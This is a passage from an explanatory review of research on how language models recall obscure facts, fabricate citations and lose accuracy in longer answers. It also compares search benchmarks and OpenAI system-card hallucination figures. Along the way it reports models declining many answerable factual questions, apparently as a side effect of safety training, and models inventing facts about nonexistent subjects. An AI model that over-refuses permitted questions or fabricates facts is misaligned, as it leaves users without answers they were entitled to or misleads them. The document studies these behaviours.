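The reference facts are also incomplete. They come from Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages per subject, and 20 pages contain only about 41% of the information in 200 pages. If people have written far more about popular subjects, the 20 pages omit more of the information about them, and the test may overstate how well models cover those subjects. In the main experiment, the sources contradicted 11.5% of the 20 models' claims and neither supported nor contradicted another 24.2%, some of which may be true.

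Some of the omissions may reflect caution rather than a lack of knowledge. When Giordano and Razniewski compared ten kinds of subject, GPT-5.4 gave no facts about 32 of 100 people, compared with at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect this is a side effect of safety training. They also tested the three models on 100 subjects that do not exist, such as the "Valdora Strait", for which the right response was an empty list. GPT-5.4 invented facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91.

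Even the least popular group was not very obscure. Every subject had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten statements in Wikidata, so the test doesn't measure how well models recall facts about the many people, places and companies that have no article.

### Famous names and obscure details

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes asking a series of models about Hackergame, an annual computer-security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones from the 2023 contest.

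Li then tested 201 models on 1,400 factual questions. For 557 questions drawn from Wikidata, Li compared the share of models that answered correctly with two measures of how well known the subject is. That share had a correlation of 0.50 with the number of Wikipedia language editions covering the subject and 0.77 with English Wikipedia page views. Once Li included page views, the number of language editions added nothing to the prediction. Page views probably track how much people write about a subject in English, which makes up much of the training text. However, Li had page views for only 78 of the questions.

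Neither measure fully explains which facts models know. Li also compared questions that ask for a name with questions that ask for a year, usually the year someone founded an institution or opened a bridge:

| Wikipedia language editions | Questions | Correct on names | Correct on years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 126 | 30% | 26% | 4 points |
| 6–15 | 127 | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| 16 or more | 39 | 73% | 47% | 26 points |

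Models did worse on years at every level of fame, as expected when answers must be exact, but the gap widened as subjects became more famous. Li's explanation is that thousands of texts name a famous bridge but only a small fraction of them give its opening year, so training reinforces the name far more than the year. On this view, a model's knowledge of a fact depends on how often its training text states that fact, and the subject's fame is only a rough guide.

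The most famous group has only 39 questions, and it may contain a different mix of bridges, museums and universities from the other two, which matters because recall varies considerably with the kind of subject. After adjusting for the number of language editions, Li found that models knew the founding years of journals about 20 percentage points more often than expected, and those of towns and other places 31 points less often. A plausible explanation is that each citation of a journal article repeats the journal's name next to a year, whereas a town's founding date is often in a single paragraph of history and most writing about the town concerns other things. However, Li did not count how often training text states each fact.

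Li also asked models to name the field of each of 345 computer scientists, and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them. Citation counts and a related index of research output together explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognised each researcher. Models recognised researchers with at least 10,000 citations 59% of the time. Yet every model recognised Tri Dao, who had about 3,000 citations, presumably because he created FlashAttention, a widely used method for running language models faster. Models recognised researchers with common East Asian names about half as often as those with distinctive names. Some of the citation counts are wrong because the database merged people who share a name.

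*KGHaluBench* also tests separately whether a model knows what a subject is and whether it knows details about it. It picks a subject at random from Wikidata and asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three specified facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, his place of birth and his children. Software checks whether the overview matches a description of the right subject and, if it does, checks the three facts.

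Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters described the wrong thing in 55% of the overviews they attempted, compared with 12% for the largest commercial models. The gap was smaller for missing or wrong details, at about 52% compared with 27%. About 40% of the stronger models' answers had exactly one of the three facts missing or wrong. A reader could easily trust such an answer because it is about the right person and mostly correct.

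The comparison may overstate how well small models do on details. *KGHaluBench* checks details only when a model's overview matches the subject, and small models probably produce matching overviews mainly for better-known subjects. If small and large models were tested on details of the same subjects, the gap between them would probably be wider.

Larger models recall more facts. Across 93 open models, Li found that accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Li also sorted the questions into seven levels of difficulty, based on which of six reference models could answer them. Lower accuracy at the harder levels is therefore expected and is not separate evidence about obscurity.

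Newer models do not seem to recall many more facts than older models of the same size. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that factual recall accuracy at a fixed size rose by about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It would have risen by about 15 points a year if recall had improved as quickly as performance on general ability tests. If this continues, better recall of obscure facts will have to come mainly from larger models or from search.

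Li's scoring counts a refusal as a failure, which makes cautious models look less knowledgeable. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%. On the third-hardest level, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. The newer model may know just as much, but the test doesn't measure what a model knows when it declines to answer.

The same difficulty affects SimpleQA Verified, a test with 1,000 short factual questions. Google's official score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40 would score 62.5%. The research group Epoch AI reports only the first share, which would be 50%, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page. In August 2026 it also began telling models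 not to abstain and withdrew the scores measured without that instruction. Both scores combine results from all the questions, so they do not show how accuracy changes with topic rarity.

### References on broad and narrow topics

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula for how recall depends on both topic rarity and model size. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics form six groups of four, each running from broad to narrow. One group is "education", "girls education", "school dropout" and "school dropout prevention in rural areas". They estimated each topic's rarity by counting the works on it in OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly publications, and found 5.9 million on education and 32 on preventing school dropout in rural areas.

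Software called SourceVerify looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, journal and identifier with real records. A matching field adds to the score, a field that the software cannot confirm adds nothing, and a contradicted field subtracts. If the title, authors and year are right, the journal is wrong and the identifier is missing, the reference scores

$$\frac{0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 - 0.15}{0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.15} = 0.6$$

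Smith and colleagues then multiply this by 1 if the work is relevant to the topic, 0.5 if it is partly relevant and 0 if it is irrelevant. They call the result "quality". Because it includes relevance, it differs from the share of references that are real.

They fitted the formula to 16 models with published sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19$$

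where *P* is the number of parameters in billions and *S* is the number of works on the topic. Smith and colleagues define *P* simply as the parameter count, but the coefficients make sense only if it is in billions. With the full count, a 405-billion-parameter model would score almost exactly 1 on every topic.

For climate change, with about 1.2 million works, a model of that size has

$$z = 1.48 \times 2.61 + 0.46 \times 6.08 - 5.19 = 1.47$$

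which gives a quality of 0.81. For preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32 works, *z* is −0.64 and quality is 0.35. The curve is S-shaped, so scores change fastest in the middle and level off near 0 and 1.

| Model size | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Digital financial services (34,424 works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
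| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

According to the formula, a topic with a tenth as many works needs a model about twice as large to get the same score.

Smith and colleagues chose this shape because of a theory about how networks store facts. In this theory, a network has fewer internal dimensions than facts to store, so the facts overlap and interfere with each other. Repeating a fact in the training text strengthens its signal, and a larger network has less interference. The model can recall a fact when its signal is stronger than the interference. The data fit this theory, but they would also fit other explanations in which frequency and size both help.

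The errors of small models look like crude guessing. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, eight of them to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3 8B listed an author called Smith on all 24 topics. Larger models more often name a real paper but get a bibliographic detail wrong.

#### How well the formula predicts

Model size alone explains 42% of the variation in the scores, and adding topic explains another 18%. The remaining 40% includes large differences between models of the same size. For example, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32, while Qwen3 8B with its reasoning mode off averaged 0.05. Differences in training text or methods are a likely cause.

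DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. It wasn't among the 16 models used to fit the formula, which predicts scores of 0.91 and 0.56 for a model of its size. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the 16 models, which had at most 405 billion parameters.

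The contrast between 0.90 and 0.43 exaggerates the role of rarity for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each score rests on at most ten references, and across all 24 topics the correlation between the model's scores and the number of works was only 0.02. Smith and colleagues point out that the model's average was already 0.85, which leaves little room for well-known topics to score higher. That explanation works less well for Grok 3, which had an average of 0.69 and a correlation of −0.04. The other 36 models all had larger positive correlations, and the median for all 38 was 0.55. Rarity therefore matters for most models, but users cannot always rely on it to predict a particular model's errors.

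A narrower topic also leaves the model fewer works to choose from. For "education", it can list the ten it recalls best out of millions. For "school dropout prevention in rural areas", it has to find ten among very few, and a classic book on education would count as partly relevant at best. The scores therefore reflect both how rare the topic is and how much choice the model has.

Another result from Smith and colleagues avoids much of this problem. They looked up citation counts for the works that each model recalled correctly. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the small model mostly recalled famous papers, while the large one also recalled less famous ones. This is consistent with the idea that frequent mentions make a reference easier to recall and that larger models need fewer of them.

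Matthew Smith, the lead author, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in its success. The other four authors checked the software against human judgement without using his ratings. It matched human judgement on 94% of 301 ratings and never classified a fabricated reference as real. In all 17 disagreements, it failed to confirm a real paper whose reference contained a mistake. This suggests the software does not inflate the scores. But if it misses real papers more often on obscure topics, where databases may have poorer records, it would exaggerate the effect of rarity.

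### Citations in six literature reviews

In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon and colleagues (2025) studied the references GPT-4o gives within one field, mental health. In June 2025 they asked it to write reviews of about 2,000 words, with at least 20 citations, on three disorders. Major depressive disorder has a very large research literature, binge eating disorder has a smaller one, and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance) has the smallest. For each disorder they asked for a general overview and a specialised review of treatments delivered by app or website.

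They then searched for all 176 citations by hand. A citation counted as fabricated if no real publication closely matched its title and authors.

| Disorder | General review | Specialised review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |
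| All three | 17 of 102 (17%) | 18 of 74 (24%) | 35 of 176 (20%) |

Fabricated citations were much rarer for depression than for binge eating disorder or body dysmorphic disorder. Specialised reviews had more of them than general reviews for binge eating disorder but fewer for body dysmorphic disorder, and the overall difference between the two types of review was not statistically significant (P = 0.21). The results therefore do not support a general rule that narrower questions produce more fabricated citations.

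Many of the real citations also contained mistakes, most often in the identifier that links to the article. The share of real citations with no errors was 64% for depression, 60% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. The 29% is 10 of 34 citations. The paper's abstract gives 20 of 34, but the counts for the two reviews add up to 10.

The biggest weakness is that there were only six responses. Each of the first six percentages in the "general" and "specialised" columns comes from a single response, so running the same prompt again might have given a quite different figure. The statistical tests treat the 176 citations as independent, but an error in one citation may make errors in others from the same review more likely. For example, if GPT-4o invented a paper by one researcher early in a review, it might then invent more by the same researcher. With two responses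 per disorder, it is hard to tell an effect of the disorder from chance variation between responses.

The demand for 20 citations may also have encouraged fabrication. According to Linardon and colleagues, researchers had run more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. A careful human reviewer could have filled out the list with related work, but might have preferred to say there weren't enough trials.

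GPT-4o is also an old model. In Smith and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.92 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.88 on whether their references matched real publications, before any adjustment for relevance. Those models only had to list ten references on a topic, not write a review, so their scores don't show how often they would fabricate references in a review.

### Other differences between well-known and obscure topics

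Kandpal and colleagues report that the number of relevant documents is both correlated with accuracy and causally linked to it. The more recent tests compared existing topics, and well-known and obscure topics differ in many ways besides the amount of text about them. Smith and colleagues say that a direct test would require training models on text in which researchers vary how often a concept appears. Until someone does this with large models, it is unclear how much of the fall in accuracy on obscure topics comes from frequency itself.

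Reference answers are more likely to be wrong for obscure subjects than for well-known ones. Li found that Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, while Wikipedia gave 2017, and that Wikidata still placed Roku's headquarters in Los Gatos, which the company had left in 2019. In Li's checks of rarely discussed subjects, about 95% of the founding years agreed with other web sources, but only 25% of the headquarters did. When Li corrected some of the wrong reference answers, those questions moved from the hardest level to the third-hardest, because models that had answered correctly had been marked wrong.

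Obscure subjects are also more likely to share a name with something else. In an early version of Li's test, about 12% of the Wikidata questions at the three hardest levels were ambiguous, such as "In what year was Putnam founded?", which could refer to several places. A model may get such a question wrong because the question is too vague, even if it knows the answer. Li rewrote many of these questions to include a country or region and later excluded others, but a user asking a short question about a small town may not think to add that detail.

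Recall also varied with founding date. On average, 40% of models answered correctly about institutions and places founded between 1900 and 1950, the highest share for any period, compared with 26% for those founded since 2000. Li suggests that older institutions have had time to build up more complete documentation, while those from before 1800 have fewer digital records.

The link with frequency may also weaken when a model has trained on an enormous amount of text. In *Memory vs. Context*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. Seventeen of the models gave the true answer more often for countries that people write about frequently. But in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the country's frequency made no difference. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models, which trained on a reported 36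 trillion tokens (pieces of words), may have seen even the less discussed capitals often enough to learn them well. They also suggest that the word counts they used may not match the models' actual training text well.

This test of memory is unusual because the model has to choose between what it learned in training and what the prompt says. A country's capital is also among the best-known facts about it. The result suggests that how often a fact appears in training data stops mattering once the fact is common enough. There could still be large gaps in recall of obscure facts.

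### How far search closes the gap

Mallen and colleagues repeated their test after giving the models passages that a separate program retrieved for each question. The passages greatly improved accuracy on questions about obscure topics. Kandpal and colleagues also found that retrieval made accuracy depend less on how many relevant documents were in the training text.

Mallen and colleagues then designed a system that decides whether to retrieve passages based on the subject's popularity. The model relies on memory for popular subjects and uses retrieved text for the rest. *On the Role of Long-tail Knowledge in Retrieval Augmented Large Language Models* (Li and colleagues, 2024) similarly used a score to estimate whether a question concerns long-tail knowledge. Retrieving documents only for those questions made the system more than four times as fast as existing retrieval systems and improved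 the results. Both systems depend on identifying obscure questions in advance, and popularity is an imperfect guide. Li's results on names and years suggest that a system based on popularity might rely on the model's memory for the opening year of a famous bridge, when looking it up would be more reliable.

These tests are a poor guide to how much of the gap remains today. Mallen and colleagues worked with GPT-3 and other models of its time, which only received passages from a retrieval program. Current chatbots can write their own queries, read several pages and search again if they don't find the answer. In their review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) still describe persistent failures on rare knowledge and say researchers understand them poorly. Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval for very rare topics but did not test it.

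Search probably helps most when a good index exists. The 32 works on preventing school dropout in rural areas came from a search of the index OpenAlex, and a model with access to it could run the same search and copy the references. The founding date of a small town may be harder to find, because it may be on only one local website, or two websites may give different dates.

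## Experiments that ask for the same fact in short and long answers

Recall tests compare subjects that differ in many ways at once. To isolate the effect of a longer answer, researchers can keep the fact or the subject the same and change only how much the model has to write. Two groups did this in 2025, and both found lower accuracy in longer answers, but the effect was much larger in one experiment than in the other, and their explanations conflict.

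### Five facts, asked one at a time and all at once

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) describes SLAQ, a test built from 600 Wikipedia articles in 15 fields, half with many readers and half with few. OpenAI's o3-mini model wrote five short questions about each article and one long question that combined them. For the Punic Wars, one short question asks when the First Punic War took place, and another asks who the famous Carthaginian general in the second was. The long question asks for a discussion of all five points. The researchers checked the questions by hand and found problems in 77 of the 3,600.

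Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered every question separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash then marked each fact as right or wrong. Its marks matched a human marker's on 92% of the short answers and about 95% of the facts in the long ones. Facts missing from the long answer counted as wrong.

Most models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right in either format. All but the two smallest did better when asked one question at a time. On 73–78% of the facts, a typical model was either right in both formats or wrong in both. This figure can overstate consistency, since two wrong answers count as agreement even if they contradict each other. For example, a model that dated the First Punic War to 264–243 BCE in one answer and 264–241 AD in the other would count as consistent, because both are wrong.

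Obaid ul Islam and colleagues therefore add a signed score, which gives 1 to a fact that is right in both formats, −1 to one that is wrong in both, and 0 to the rest. Every model scored below zero, from −0.01 to −0.51, and they describe this as their most critical finding. But the signed score is the same as

$$\text{accuracy on short questions} + \text{accuracy on long questions} - 1$$

so a negative score means only that the two accuracies average less than 50%. It adds nothing about consistency.

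The agreement rate is also hard to compare between models. If agreement is 75%, the model with the best signed score was right both times on 37% of the facts and wrong both times on 38%, while the model with the worst score was right both times on 12% and wrong both times on 63%. If a model is right half the time in each format, its short and long answers would agree on 50% of facts by chance. If it is right a quarter of the time, they would agree on 62.5%. Similar agreement rates therefore don't mean that the models are equally consistent, although Obaid ul Islam and colleagues read them that way.

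On the remaining 22–27% of facts, a model was right in one format and wrong in the other, and the short answer was usually the right one. In those cases, the model could produce the fact when asked for it alone but failed to when it also had to provide four others.

The researchers also looked for internal differences in four Qwen models with up to 4 billion parameters. They switched off one component at a time and recorded how much the model's preference for the correct words weakened. When a model got a fact right in both formats, the components that mattered for the two answers overlapped slightly more (0.316, where 1 means identical sets) than when it got only one right (0.272). A classifier using six measures of this kind distinguished the two cases with 76–78% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier needs the model's short and long answers as well as the correct answer,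 so it cannot warn a user in advance.

### The order of the facts

In the long answers, models got the first fact right 51.3% of the time and the fifth 30.1% of the time, with accuracy falling about five points at each position. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues conclude that handling several requests at once puts a growing load on the model.

That conclusion holds only if the fifth facts are no harder than the first when asked for alone. The paper doesn't give accuracy by position for the short questions, but its other figures suggest that the fifth facts were harder. Most models got only 30–50% of the short questions right, a lower rate than for the first facts in long answers. Asking for four more facts at the same time shouldn't make the first one easier, except perhaps by adding a little context, so the first facts were probably easier than average. This could happen if o3-mini worked through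 each article in order, from the opening definition to finer details.

The choice of facts probably explains some of the 21-point fall, and shuffling the five requests and asking again would show how much. Omissions may also explain part of it, since a small model that covers three points and stops gets zero for the other two. A reader could spot such an omission more easily than a false date.

### Runs of right and wrong answers

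Right and wrong answers also came in runs. The chance that the next fact was right rose from about 30% with no preceding run of right answers to 57% after four right answers in a row. It fell from 45% with no preceding run of wrong answers to 24% after three wrong answers in a row. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues describe this as momentum, in which errors or successes lead to more of the same.

Runs like these can appear even if no answer affects the next. Suppose a model gets 70% of facts right on popular topics and 20% on obscure ones, and half of the topics are popular and half obscure. Its overall accuracy is 45%. After four right answers in a row, the topic is almost certainly popular, so the next answer has about a 70% chance of being right. After three wrong answers, the topic is probably obscure, and the chance drops to 22.5%. SLAQ deliberately mixes popular and obscure topics, and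 its figures combine 16 models of different ability, so some runs were inevitable.

To find out whether one error causes another, researchers have to compare answers about the same subject, or insert an error and see whether others follow. The other 2025 experiment used both methods.

### How researchers check a long answer

Checking a long answer is harder than marking five known facts, because the model decides what to include. Two sets of prompts and checking methods are in wide use. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, asks for biographies. Software splits each one into short statements and checks them against a Wikipedia page. LongFact, from Jerry Wei and colleagues in 2024, asks for detailed answers about broad concepts or about specific objects such as people and places. Its checking method, SAFE, works as follows:

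1. Split the answer into short statements.
2. Rewrite each statement so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title.
3. Discard statements that are irrelevant to the question.
4. Search Google for each remaining statement, five times by default.
5. Judge whether the results support it.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with human judgement on 786 statements from biographies. FActScore agreed with the majority of three human checkers on 70% of the statements. Its main fault is relying on a single page. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, for example, it counts the statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* as unsupported because Flaherty's page doesn't mention it, although the film's page does. SAFE agreed with the checkers on 84%, but took 28 minutes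 and cost about 50 cents per answer.

Their own method, BAFE, first checks a Wikipedia page and searches Google only for statements that the page doesn't support. It agreed with people on 89% of statements and cost about 7 cents per answer. The 11% disagreement rate is higher than the share of false claims in most of the answers the researchers went on to study. BAFE can still compare short answers with long ones if it errs equally often on both. But if longer answers contain more obscure details, and a quick search misses the evidence for some of them, BAFE would exaggerate how much accuracy falls with length.

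### Longer answers about the same subject

Zhao and colleagues asked an August 2024 version of GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They kept the prompts the same except for the requested length, which ranged from 100 to 500 words.

In the biographies, claim accuracy fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. In the descriptions, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9% over the full range of lengths. These drops are small, but longer answers also contain more claims. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has almost nine times as many false claims as a 100-word one.

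Most of the loss of accuracy seems to come early. If a longer biography keeps the claims of the shorter one and adds new ones at a steady rate, the figures imply that about 90% of the claims in the second hundred words are accurate, and about 89% of those in the next three hundred. Accuracy by sentence in another of the experiments fits this pattern, with 97% of the claims right in the first sentence, 92% in the second, and 91% in everything after the first. GPT-4o apparently opened with the facts it was most likely to get right.

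### Three explanations for the fall

One possible cause is that one error leads to others. Zhao and colleagues marked each claim in a biography as supported or not, and calculated how well each mark predicted later ones. They measured this against each biography's own average, so differences in difficulty between subjects cannot make errors appear to cluster, as they can in SLAQ. The correlation was only about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and close to zero between claims further apart.

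They then introduced an error into the opening sentence of a biography, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there.

| | First sentence | Second sentence | Everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opening | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Opening with a planted error | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The planted errors hardly affected the text that followed, which rules out a general tendency for small errors to ruin the rest of an answer, at least in GPT-4o. But a wrong birth date has few consequences for the rest of a biography, and an error about which person it describes would probably cause more mistakes.

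A second possible cause is the amount of text the model has already written. To test this, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 to 500 words about a person's early life or personal life, then 200 words about the person's career. They checked only the career section, and its accuracy stayed between 92.3% and 92.8% however much text came before it. This conflicts with the idea of a growing load in SLAQ. The difference may come from model size, or it may arise because GPT-4o could choose which career facts to mention, whereas the SLAQ models had to supply particular ones.

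Zhao and colleagues favour the third explanation, that a model runs out of facts it can state reliably. They compared answers that spent 400 words on one part of a person's life with answers that spent 200 words on each of two parts. They combined the answers so that both versions covered the same parts in the same number of words.

| Parts of the biography | 400 words on one part at a time | 200 words on each of two parts |
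|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 86.0% | 88.3% |
| Early life and personal life | 82.5% | 85.4% |

Claims were 2 to 3 points more accurate when the model could move on sooner. Zhao and colleagues also read answers of different lengths and found more speculation and filler in the longer ones.

This is good evidence that asking for more than a model can reliably provide lowers accuracy, and it supports the argument that an open overview lets a model choose the facts it is most likely to get right. Not every error in a long answer has this cause, though. GPT-4o's 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru gives February 2010 as the date he became chief justice of a high court. The 200-word version gives 2009, which Zhao and colleagues identify as wrong. The model had already given a different date for the same event in the shorter answer, so this error looks more like those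 in SLAQ than like the result of having no more reliable facts to add.

### Concepts, objects and people

Neither experiment covers the models that OpenAI released after GPT-4o. OpenAI tested several of them on LongFact and FActScore prompts in August 2025 but did not vary the length of the answers. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used its o3 model to list the claims in each answer that were relevant to the prompt. Other copies of o3 then checked the claims against the web in batches of ten, marking each as true, false or unsure.

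Two charts in the card, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, give error rates per claim:

| Model | Concepts, no browsing | Objects, no browsing | People, no browsing | Concepts, browsing | Objects, browsing | People, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
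| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% | – | – | – |

Without browsing, every model made the most errors about people and the fewest about concepts. Errors about people were about three times as common as errors about concepts for gpt-5-thinking, and about sixteen times as common for o4-mini. The small gpt-5-thinking-nano did as well as gpt-5-thinking on concepts but made twice as many errors about people. This fits the finding from recall tests that extra parameters mainly help with less common facts. GPT-4o's error rate on people was 5.6%, close to the 5.5% that Zhao and colleagues found in their shortest biographies using a different checking method.

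Browsing removed most of the difference. The error rate on questions about people fell from 37.7% to 5.1% for o4-mini and from 3.7% to 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking. Browsing helped much less on questions about concepts, and o4-mini did slightly worse with it.

These comparisons vary several properties of a question at once. Writers often explain a concept in general statements, but a biography is full of dates, places and job titles. The people are also likely to be more obscure than the concepts, so both topic rarity and answer precision may contribute to the gap. The charts also don't show how many claims each answer contained, so a model that wrote short, cautious biographies would look better than one that made more claims.

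### Errors per claim and errors per response

A user may care less about the share of false claims than about whether the answer contains a serious mistake. OpenAI measured both on prompts representative of ChatGPT use, with browsing available:

| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
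| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The two rates for gpt-5-thinking are nearly equal, even though a response makes seven or eight claims that could each be wrong, because the first column counts minor and major errors and the second counts only major ones. If the errors were independent, about 29% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and about 70% of o3's would contain an error of either kind. The actual shares could be lower if errors tend to fall in the same responses, but OpenAI did not publish them.

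The exact percentages are also uncertain, because the grading model agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find real errors that people had missed. The ranking of models is probably more reliable than any one percentage.

With browsing, gpt-5-thinking had an error rate of 4.5% on everyday prompts but only 0.7–1.0% on LongFact and FActScore. Differences between the graders may explain part of the gap. The questions may also matter, because these public tests mostly ask for descriptions of well-documented subjects, while people also ask ChatGPT about prices, rules, products and recent events, for which a suitable source may be harder to find.

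Later figures are hard to compare with these. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the thinking version of GPT-5.2, with browsing, made errors in fewer than 1% of claims in each of five areas, including law, tax and current events. Aigazine, a news site, gave the model's overall rates as 0.8% of claims with an error and 5.8% of responses with a major error. In the same comparison, the older gpt-5-thinking had rates of 1.1% and 7.3%, rather than the 4.5% and 4.8% reported in August, so OpenAI presumably changed the prompts, the grader or the settings. The response rate in the newer figures is about seven times the claim rate, even though it excludes minor errors. OpenAI explains in the launch announcement that the rates differ because most responses contain many claims.

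OpenAI tested its 2026 models on harder prompts. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for an August update to ChatGPT, covers three sets: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had reported errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate was about 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three. The hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card uses only the user-reported conversations, and OpenAI found substantially fewer errors there than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither section includes LongFact or FActScore, so neither directly repeats the comparison between concepts, objects and people.

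Answers also became shorter in some of these releases. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says the update makes facts more reliable and answers more focused. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the updated Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters, compared with 1,922 for GPT-5.5 Instant. Cutting length by about a fifth is unlikely to explain much of a 60% fall in errors, because length had little effect on the accuracy of GPT-4o's claims.

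Shorter answers can also lose useful content. GPT-6 Sol's HealthBench answers were about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and it scored 47.1 before any adjustment for length, compared with 55.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the lower score partly to the answers covering fewer of the details that earn points on the test. GPT-6 Sol did not score lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on a version of the test limited to points on which doctors agree.

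### Length compared with topic

The results from Zhao and colleagues make it possible to compare the two effects within one model, using the share of claims that their method did not support:

| | 100 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 5.5% | 9.5% |
| Descriptions of other subjects | 1.9% | 3.1% |

GPT-4o's error rate depended more on what the answer was about than on how long it was. Making an answer five times longer raised the error rate by a factor of 1.6 or 1.7, while switching from descriptions to biographies roughly tripled it at either length. Within biographies, 200-word career sections were about 92.5% accurate. Career and early-life sections of that length together averaged 88.3%, which implies about 84% for early life. Claims about a person's early life were therefore about twice as likely to be wrong as claims about their career.

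The much larger 21-point fall in SLAQ is a poor estimate of what happens when someone asks a current chatbot five questions at once. It comes from small models, includes omissions, and is probably due in part to harder facts in later positions.

OpenAI's figures don't show whether length has the same effect on frontier models, because they don't compare short and long answers about the same subject. The effect probably persists when a model works from memory, since any model that knows some facts better than others could run short of reliable ones in a long answer. With browsing, the effect may be small in percentage points. If gpt-5-thinking's 1.0% error rate on questions about people rose by the same factor as GPT-4o's, it would still be below 2%. But a report with 200 claims would then contain three or four errors, which a reader couldn't easily identify.

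## Tests of exhaustive lists and research reports

Even with web search, a model answering a broad question has to find every fact that belongs in the answer and copy each one correctly. Researchers test this with agents, models that decide what to search for and which pages to open. In some tests, the agent has to produce a complete table, which researchers compare with a reference table. In others, it has to write a research report. There is no single correct report, so the scores depend much more on the grader.

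### Grading a table

*WideSearch*, which researchers at ByteDance released in August 2025, has 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Each one specifies the columns of a table for the agent to fill in. One asks for every concert Taylor Swift gave on tour from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, name, country, city and venue, and its reference table has 533 rows. Reference tables average about 940 cells for the English questions and 2,000 for the Chinese ones. On a sample of 100 questions, people took an average of 2.3 hours and consulted an average of 44 web pages per question.

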